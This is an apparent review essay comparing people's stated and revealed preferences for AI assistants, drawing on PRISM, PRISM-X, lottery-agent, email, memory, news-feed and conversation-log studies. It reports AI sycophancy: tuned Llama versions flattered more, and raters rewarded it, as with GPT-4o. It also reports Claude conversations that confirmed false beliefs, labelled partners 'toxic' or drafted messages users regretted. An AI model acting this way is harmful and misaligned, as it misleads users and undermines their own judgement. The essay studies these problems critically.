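The profiles captured more than general quality, however, because it mattered which priority went with which profile. The average γ was 0.93 when the researchers used only the profiles, but it fell to −0.06 when they paired each priority with the profile for a different attribute. People's priorities therefore had a modest connection with the specific attributes they named. With ratings on a 100-point scale, a relative priority one point higher added less than a point to the weight.

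### What the survey didn't ask

Length was the strongest predictor of an answer's score, although it was not in the survey. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, compared with 3.69 for relevance and almost nothing for cautionary phrases. Lists and headings raised the score by 1.93 points, and refusals or phrases such as "as an AI" lowered it by 2.14.

This doesn't show that participants misjudged themselves, because nobody had asked them about length. They tended to see longer answers as more factual and as covering more viewpoints, so they may have rewarded length as a sign of something they had asked for. The median answer had only 57 words, so a longer one may often have contained more information. The result is therefore weak evidence that people want long answers from today's assistants, which don't have the study's length limit.

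When people mentioned length, their comments were consistent with their ratings. PRISM invited participants to comment freely after each conversation, and those who asked for shorter answers more often in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. This held when Chen, Zheng and Zhu counted only comments from earlier conversations. But people's relative priorities for the seven surveyed attributes did not detectably help predict how much they rewarded length.

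So a team that wants to know how long its answers should be would do better to ask about length than whether people value helpfulness or factuality. The evidence has gaps, though. The rules for finding these comments caught only about a fifth of the requests, and requests made right after a conversation had no clear link with the ratings in that conversation, where one would expect the link to be strongest.

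### Can personal information predict the next choice?

Chen, Zheng and Zhu also tested whether personal information helps predict which of two answers someone will rate higher. A simple model that used no personal information was right 65.8% of the time. Adding comments from the person's other conversations, the most useful personal information, raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points. Replacing the simple model with a better one that also used no personal information raised it by 1.11 points. Adding the priorities people gave in a survey produced no detectable improvement.

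The researchers found stable differences between people, above all in how much they reward length, but with a median of six conversations each, they couldn't estimate any one person's weights well. When they split each person's conversations in half, the weights from the two halves had an average correlation of only 0.02. This doesn't mean that everyone wants the same thing, because simulations with real differences of the estimated size produced correlations about as low.

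Noise of this kind can make self-knowledge look worse than it is. If a study estimates each person's weights and compares them with her statements, random error shrinks the correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of statements × reliability of weights)

Suppose the statements have a reliability of 0.8 and the weights have a reliability of 0.05. Even if everyone knew their own weights perfectly, the observed correlation would be only √(0.8 × 0.05), or 0.2. Estimating γ from everyone's ratings at once largely avoids this problem, which is a good reason to trust it more than comparing individual profiles.

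### The same people, 22 months later

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stated preferences change over time, which might also explain why they fail to match behaviour. In September 2025, the researchers showed 530 of the original participants the descriptions of a good AI they had written in 2023, and 92.0% agreed or strongly agreed that these still reflected their preferences. Over the same period, the share who used AI language models every day rose from 5.3% to 32.3%.

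This result probably overstates how stable their preferences were, because people who have just read their own words may be reluctant to disown them. A stricter test would have had participants write a new description before seeing the old one. Nearly half (46.8%) also edited the text. Kirk and colleagues describe the edits as small, but the average edit was 121 characters, or roughly 20 words, and the original PRISM descriptions averaged only about 40. The edits may include both added details and changes of mind.

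The participants then talked to four versions of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, without knowing which was which. The table shows how often they liked each version's first answer in a conversation best.

| Version | Share of first picks |
|---|---|
| Tuned on the participant's own 2023 ratings as well as everyone else's | 31.8% |
| Tuned on everyone's ratings together | 28.5% |
| Not tuned on PRISM | 22.0% |
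| Given a written description of the participant | 17.7% |

Individual tuning added little. After whole conversations, participants rated the individually tuned version 1.46 points higher on a 100-point scale than the version tuned on everyone's ratings. The difference in how often they ranked each version first could have been due to chance.

The poor result for written descriptions does not establish that describing people in words makes answers worse. Half of the descriptions contained only demographic details, and the version that used written descriptions also gave the shortest answers. Once Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, its disadvantage in picks and rankings was no longer statistically significant. They also used fairly small models, and larger ones might make better use of a description.

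Both tuned versions were half a point more sycophantic than the others on a ten-point scale, and participants gave higher ratings to more sycophantic conversations even after adjustment for length. This controlled experiment found the same pattern OpenAI had seen with GPT-4o. The result doesn't by itself contradict what people had said they wanted, because the study didn't measure whether those who rated flattery higher had asked for an AI that doesn't flatter.

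*PRISM-X* also shows how much agreement one can reasonably expect. After each set of conversations, participants rated and ranked the four versions. They ranked their highest-rated version first only 68.8% of the time, although both judgements concerned the same conversations. These explicit judgements agreed with behaviour, such as which version people replied to first or how much they typed, about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with about 25% for unrelated measures. But how much people type is a doubtful measure of preference, because they may type a lot when they are enjoying a conversation or when they have to explain themselves again.

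### Written instructions against past choices

PRISM participants described an AI in general, with nothing at stake. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang gave 267 Americans a more specific task and paid them according to the results. Participants made 13 choices between lotteries, such as between a certain sum and a good chance of a larger one. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves, not knowing that the researchers would compare them with the agents' predictions.

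An agent that saw a person's past choices between lotteries correctly predicted 74% of her new ones, and an agent that saw only her written instructions predicted 71%. An agent with no information about her still got 65%, because some lotteries are plainly better than others. An agent that saw just two well-chosen past choices did as well as the one that saw the instructions.

Past choices had an advantage in this test because the task was to predict more choices of the same kind, which is agreement between similar methods in Campbell and Fiske's sense. Ellis and Huang have a good reply. They had Claude write instructions from each person's 13 choices, and an agent that saw only this text predicted 73% of the new choices, about as many as an agent that saw the choices. Text can evidently carry most of the information, but people left some of it out of their own instructions. These averaged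 239 characters, against 1,546 for Claude's, and used words such as "highest" and "chance" where Claude wrote about expected value.

So the participants may have had more trouble putting what they wanted into words than knowing what it was. The problem was worse for people whose choices departed from standard economic theory, such as those who preferred the safer option in one pair but switched when both options became proportionally riskier. A rule that covers such choices is harder to write down.

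The averages also hide large differences between participants. Past choices worked better for 46% of them, instructions for 28%, and the two did equally well for the rest. Participants could choose which agent would act for them, but among those for whom the choice made a difference, 56% picked the better agent, which is not clearly better than chance. Most chose the agent they expected to do better, so their mistake was in judging the agents rather than their own taste in lotteries. Letting users decide how an assistant learns about them therefore won't reliably give each user the best method.

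### Describing and predicting one's own choices

*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim that people don't know what drives their preferences. The researchers invented 16 situations in which someone has to write an email, varying the urgency, the effort of writing, the importance of the other person and whether the request was routine. Fifty professionals each saw 15 pairs of situations and chose the one in each pair where they would rather have AI draft the message. They then ranked the four factors by importance.

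People ranked urgency first, but it had no correlation with their choices across the 16 situations. Effort had a correlation of 0.60. A rule that weighted the factors by these rankings predicted 57.7% of the choices, compared with 58.9% for equal weights and 61.3% for weights based on behaviour.

Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion, which is too strong. Urgency had an average rank of 2.06 and effort 2.18, so participants ranked them almost equally. The gap between 57.7% and 61.3% is 27 of the 750 choices. The researchers also took the behavioural weights from correlations in those same choices, which favours the rule that uses them. A machine-learning model they tested on unseen choices got 60.5%, so the advantage isn't only an artefact of reusing the data, but it is small.

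The question also asked participants to rank how much urgency mattered, but not whether it made them want AI more or less. Someone might want help with an urgent status report but refuse it for an urgent and unusual request, because there would be no time to fix a bad draft. Urgency would then matter a great deal to them but have no overall correlation with their choices. The results fit this explanation, since participants favored AI help more for urgent routine e-mails than for urgent unusual ones, though the interaction was not statistically significant.

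Still, people seem to have overstated urgency in hindsight. They cited it in 20% of the reasons they gave while choosing, but in 66% of their reflections at the end. Stressful deadlines may be easier to remember, or people may think it sounds more professional to say they were short of time than to say they didn't feel like writing.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu cite a 2025 study that also found a weak link between statements and choices, this time in creative writing rather than e-mail. Sixty readers described their tastes, and then each chose the text they preferred in 100 pairs of short texts. Their descriptions were of limited use for predicting their choices, even though each reader made far more choices than a PRISM participant did.

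People can also change their answers once they see what they have agreed to. In *Personalization in Practice*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues studied chatbots that tailor answers to what they know about the user. Their main comparison is between what 1,200 people wanted and what chatbots gave 800 others, so it can't show whether anyone contradicted themselves. But they also asked the 800 about their own settings. After seeing what ChatGPT had stored about them in its memory, 91% of the ChatGPT users said they would keep using the feature. By the end of the study, after seeing more of its effects, only 26% wanted to keep it on.

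This large mismatch may partly reflect what participants learned after their first answer, rather than a failure to predict their own preferences. Before the study, 68% hadn't known that the memory existed, so their first answer may have been a sincere report of a view they had barely formed. Some may also have been going back to their usual settings, because the researchers had told everybody to switch personalisation on.

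Wang and colleagues offered a random half of the ChatGPT users $0.40 to share what ChatGPT's memory held about them. Among users who had any memories stored, 44% of those offered the money shared them, compared with 21% of those who weren't. The researchers link this to the "privacy paradox", in which people claim to value privacy but give it up for little money. But more than half of those offered the money refused it, and to show the paradox, one would need to know that the people who accepted were the ones who had claimed to care about privacy.

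### Surveys linked to conversation logs

Few studies have surveyed people and then examined the same people's logs. In *LLMs as Oracles*, 52 Americans reported which roles they gave AI and how often, then donated their ChatGPT or Claude histories, a total of 140,834 messages. The researchers were looking for "oracle" use, in which someone asks the model to interpret, judge or decide a personal matter for them, such as whether to leave a relationship.

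Participants underestimated how much they did this. When they saw the analysis, they were often surprised and unhappy, and many resolved to do it less. Some of the mismatch may come from the classifier's errors. The tool's simplified labels may also have contributed to their unhappiness. It labelled oracle use "Tell me what to think or do" and the alternative "Help me work it out myself", and few adults would want the first to describe them. Even so, this is fairly good evidence that people don't accurately track what they do in their own conversations. The survey's first questions didn't ask what participants would like to do.

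*Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, a master's thesis (Voncken, 2025), compares survey answers with the logs of 24 donors. It could compare them only as groups, because the answers and logs were not linked person by person. The two sources roughly agreed on how much people used ChatGPT. But survey respondents far more often described their typical prompt as a paragraph, while one-line prompts were much more common in the logs. The logs also covered a median of four kinds of task, compared with two in the survey. People probably remember the long requests they thought about and forget short follow-ups such as "shorter please".

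OpenAI has an advantage here because it holds the logs of everyone who uses ChatGPT. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) linked users' answers to an 11-question pop-up survey with automated labels of their conversations. However, the survey mainly asked whether people saw ChatGPT as more of a tool or a companion, not what they wanted from it.

No published study seems to have compared surveys, choices and logs as measures of what the same people want. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) came close to collecting the necessary data. Its participants filled in a survey and donated their ChatGPT histories, including any ratings they had given to answers. But the survey asked how often and for what purposes they used chatbots, not which qualities they wanted in an answer. To compare the methods, researchers would need to know those qualities and look for them in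 the answers participants rated and the requests they typed.

### Poor self-knowledge or mismatched measures?

If the gap between what people say they want and what they do shrinks when researchers keep the same statements but measure the behaviour differently, this suggests that the original measure didn't match the statements. This happened when Chen, Zheng and Zhu replaced word counts with other readers' judgements. If the gap shrinks when someone else puts the preference into words, as Claude did with the lotteries, it's more likely that people had trouble expressing what they wanted. If people change their answer after learning how a feature works, they may have lacked information about the product more than insight into themselves.

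Poor self-knowledge is the best explanation when the methods still disagree even though the question names the thing that varies, the measure is reliable, and the person knows what she is being offered. The e-mail experiment meets the first condition better than most studies because participants ranked the same factors that the researchers varied, but they did not say whether each factor made them want more help or less. *LLMs as Oracles* provides stronger evidence of poor self-knowledge, but it concerns what people do rather than what they want.

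Chen, Zheng and Zhu propose an experiment to distinguish between the explanations. Researchers would ask people about both abstract qualities and concrete features, then show them answers in which the two vary independently. Suppose someone says she wants short, accurate answers. If she prefers a longer answer only when it contains a fact missing from the shorter one, she described her preferences accurately. If she still prefers the longer answer when both contain the same facts, she was wrong about what she enjoys reading.

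## Which measure should count when they disagree?

Suppose a user asks for short answers but keeps rating longer ones higher, even when both contain the same facts. Both measures may be accurate, because she can approve of short answers and still enjoy long ones. Better measurement may therefore not tell the company which preference should guide its assistant, and that decision is partly a moral one.

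### Choices, statements or neither

The usual argument for relying on choices is that they involve a trade-off. Buying one product means giving up another, whereas you can say you want demanding answers without giving anything up. This argument is weaker for chatbot ratings than for purchases, since clicking thumbs-up involves no trade-off either. Choices can also be more informative. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, they guided AI agents slightly better than written instructions did. But the paper leaves cases where choices and instructions conflict to later research, because it may then be unclear what the person truly prefers.

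Others give priority to considered statements, arguing that choices also reflect impulse and habit. Liscio and colleagues argue that if someone has deliberated about a choice, the values behind it should appear in the reasons she gives, so their methods give priority to her reasons when these conflict with her choices. They tested this on a survey in which 1,376 people divided 100 points among six energy policies for a Dutch municipality and could explain their choices. Addressing the conflicts brought the estimates of people's values closer to estimates made by human evaluators, though these evaluators were not the survey respondents. The argument also applies only to people who have deliberated, and someone who ticks "honesty" halfway through a long questionnaire may have thought no harder than someone clicking thumbs-up.

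In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues treat neither measure as decisive. They argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, so preferences can differ between contexts and change over time. One response is to ask what a person would want if she knew more or thought harder. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a related test of whether she still supports how things went, judging by her later preferences.

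Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider informed preferences only a partial solution. They help when someone would change her mind on learning that an answer was false, but not when her values change, because her later self isn't necessarily better informed than her earlier one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead hold an AI to standards that suit its role. A good assistant, for example, would respect the values behind a request, avoid manipulating the user, and not pretend to know which of two very different lives she should choose. It would use what people say and choose as information rather than treat it as the target.

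This ideal leaves many cases unsettled. Two people could agree that an assistant should respect a user's autonomy, yet disagree about whether it should answer when she asks if her boyfriend is manipulating her. One might think a direct answer respects her request, while the other might think it replaces her judgement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate such standards, so someone would still have to find out what those people think.

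### How engagement can rise while benefit falls

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares online platforms to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The guest evidently likes them, so the host could refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably be fine.

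Their mathematical model gives each user an impulsive side and a considered side. She views a series of posts or videos, and while she is interested, each item gives her considered side an average value of *v*. Viewing an item also means giving up *W*, the value of what she could otherwise be doing. After each item, she is still interested with probability *q*, so her interest lasts for an average of 1/(1 − *q*) items.

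Once she has lost interest, she would like to leave. But each item has a probability *p* of tempting her impulsive side, in which case she goes on to the next without deciding to. This adds an average of p/(1 − p) items, which cost her time and give her considered side nothing. So:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

considered benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8. She then wants five items on average, and gains 1 from each. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content more tempting without making it better.

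| Chance that an item tempts her (p) | Unwanted items | Session length | Considered benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 if she visited | 0 | 0 (−4 if she visited) |

In the last row, she stays away because she decides on reflection whether to visit, and she expects a visit to leave her worse off. A platform that tracked only session length would see it grow steadily until she suddenly quit.

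Better content could also have lengthened her sessions. If it had raised *q* from 0.8 to 8/9, her average session would still have grown from five items to nine, but her benefit would have risen from 5 to 9. The platform can't distinguish these cases using session length alone. More tempting content can also be higher in quality. If *v* were 2 + 0.8*p*, raising *p* from 0 to 0.5 would increase her benefit from 5 to 6, but raising *p* to 0.8 would reduce her benefit to 4.2.

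Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform is trying to benefit its users, so greed isn't needed to explain the failure. But they also assume that the considered side's preferences are the user's real ones, so their model can't show whether considered preferences deserve priority. It also doesn't imply that all choices are poor evidence, because the considered side decides whether to visit. That decision is better evidence of benefit than session length, though it shows only that the user expects some benefit, not how much.

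The model may fit chatbots less well than video feeds, because a chatbot user usually has to type something to continue. An assistant that ended every answer with a tempting offer would be more like a feed. Ratings can also reward what pleases people at the time, as OpenAI found before it withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update.

### Young adults' ideal news feeds

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compared impulsive and considered preferences among 20 young American social media users. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react instinctively. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts, according to how much of each kind they wanted in their ideal feed. They gave more coins to high-quality sources but did not engage with them more.

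The countdown and the instruction to react instinctively probably widened this gap. Kim and colleagues wanted to study how people explain the gap, so they screened out four people who didn't show one. The results therefore can't show how common the gap is.

In later interviews, each participant chose one of three fictional users and arranged posts into an ideal feed for that person. These feeds resembled an engagement-maximising feed even less than random selections did. Participants' coin allocations also matched the feeds they built better than they matched the engagement-maximising one.

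This suggests that the coins reflected standards that participants could apply again several days later. But both tasks asked for an ideal, so the results agree partly because the methods are similar. The engagement-maximising feed also ranked posts by how Facebook users in general had responded to them, not by what the participants themselves had clicked. No participant had to use the feed they designed. A stronger test would give people their own ideal feed for a month, then let them keep it or return to their old one.

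Four participants built feeds much like the engagement-maximising one. Two did so deliberately, for instance because they were thinking like a company that wanted to keep people on its site. The other two wanted educational, trustworthy feeds but didn't know which news outlets were reliable, so their statements were a better guide to what they wanted than the posts they picked.

### Ratings and regret in Claude conversations

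Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for Claude conversations that could distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. For example, Claude might confirm a conspiracy theory, call a user's partner "toxic" or write a break-up message that the user sends unchanged. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations in December 2025.

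Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, and the pattern held across subjects. But the share was well below average when there were signs that users had actually made judgements or taken actions that conflicted with their values. Some of these users had sent messages that Claude drafted, then told it things like "it wasn't me".

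Sharma and colleagues compared different conversations rather than following the same users over time, so their ratings don't show that people enjoy these conversations and regret them later. They also identified harmful actions partly by looking for expressions of regret, and someone who has just told Claude that it ruined her relationship is unlikely to click thumbs-up. The low ratings therefore partly result from how the researchers defined the category. Anthropic adds that people who leave ratings may be unrepresentative and tend to rate especially good or bad conversations.

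The high ratings for risky conversations are more informative, but a risky conversation may not have harmed the user. Some users may have got advice that they would still endorse years later. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings could reflect a robust desire to defer to others, which they don't consider harmful in itself.

The hardest cases involve false beliefs. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief because of Claude still gave more thumbs-ups than average, and most of those who acted on such beliefs expressed continued belief rather than regret. Their ratings and statements would make the conversation look good, and their later endorsement might too, if the conversation had changed the beliefs they judged it by. Asking what they would want if they knew the truth could give a different answer, but someone else would have to decide what was true.

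### Is it paternalistic to overrule a choice?

Those who would give choices more weight can reply that what people say they want after reflection is often what they wish they wanted. A participant in the news-feed study might design a feed full of fact-checks and science, then find it dull and stop reading the news, in which case the feed would do her little good.

They can also object that overruling people's behaviour is paternalistic. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when an AI may resist a user's stated or short-term preferences for the sake of her longer-term flourishing, and who has the standing to define it. A company that decides its users' choices don't reflect what they really want could dismiss almost any complaint on the same grounds.

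This objection is strong against a company substituting its own judgement for the user's, but much weaker against following what the user has said she wants. If a student asks for frank criticism and the assistant flatters her because she rates flattery higher, the assistant is also overruling her.

When a person's choices conflict with the reasons she gives, asking her about it avoids much of the problem of deciding which should count. Liscio and colleagues propose doing this so that she can correct a misreading, change her choice or explain it further. In their tests, starting with the people whose choices and reasons differed most worked no better than standard ways of deciding whom to ask first. A chatbot could ask each user directly, though frequent questions would be annoying and their wording could influence the answers.

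### Matching the measure to the decision

No single measure suits every decision. What people choose should count for more when they can already see what matters about the options and will bear most of the consequences themselves.

The default length of answers meets both conditions fairly well. Someone who has just read two answers usually knows whether the longer one wasted her time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept learning from people's preferences in narrow contexts, and say that people often know how to trade off correctness against verbosity. The company should vary length separately from content, as in the experiment Chen, Zheng and Zhu propose. It shouldn't rely on the number of messages, because an answer that is too short can also raise that number by making people ask again.

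To set product priorities, a company should first ask people what they want, including people who don't use its product, since logs don't capture unmet wants. It should then offer the most promising features to a random group and count how many people keep using or paying for them, since people can say yes to a proposed feature without having to use it or pay for it. If a feature could become compulsive, such as a companion that starts conversations itself, continued use isn't enough, so the company should also ask users after a few months whether they are glad they had it.

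A model's written principles should rest mainly on considered judgements about how an assistant ought to behave. Many of the people these principles affect never rate an answer, such as the partner whom Claude calls toxic. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of users who say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories. This is good evidence of what those users would enjoy, but it doesn't settle whether the model should generate the stories. Copyright holders have a claim too, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest these holders might even deserve a veto.

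Ratings can still help to train a model to follow its principles, but it matters whether raters are asked if an answer is honest or if they like it. Sharma and colleagues took a scoring model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers and tested it on 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not substantially change the share of disempowering replies. So the model didn't show the clear preference for such replies that users' thumbs-ups suggest, but it didn't solve the problem either. Companies would also need to repeat their consultations, because users and norms keep changing, while preference data are a "static snapshot" (*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, 2026).

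For personal settings, a user's explicit instruction should normally come first, because it mostly affects her and she can easily withdraw it. Exceptions include requests that would harm others and acute crises, in which Sharma and colleagues put immediate safety first. If she has given no instruction, her choices are a reasonable guide. An untouched setting is weak evidence that she likes the default, since she may not know the setting exists. One of Kim and colleagues' participants complained that platforms hide such controls. If the student has asked for blunt comments but keeps rating gentle ones higher, the assistant should stay blunt and ask her once whether she wants to change the setting.
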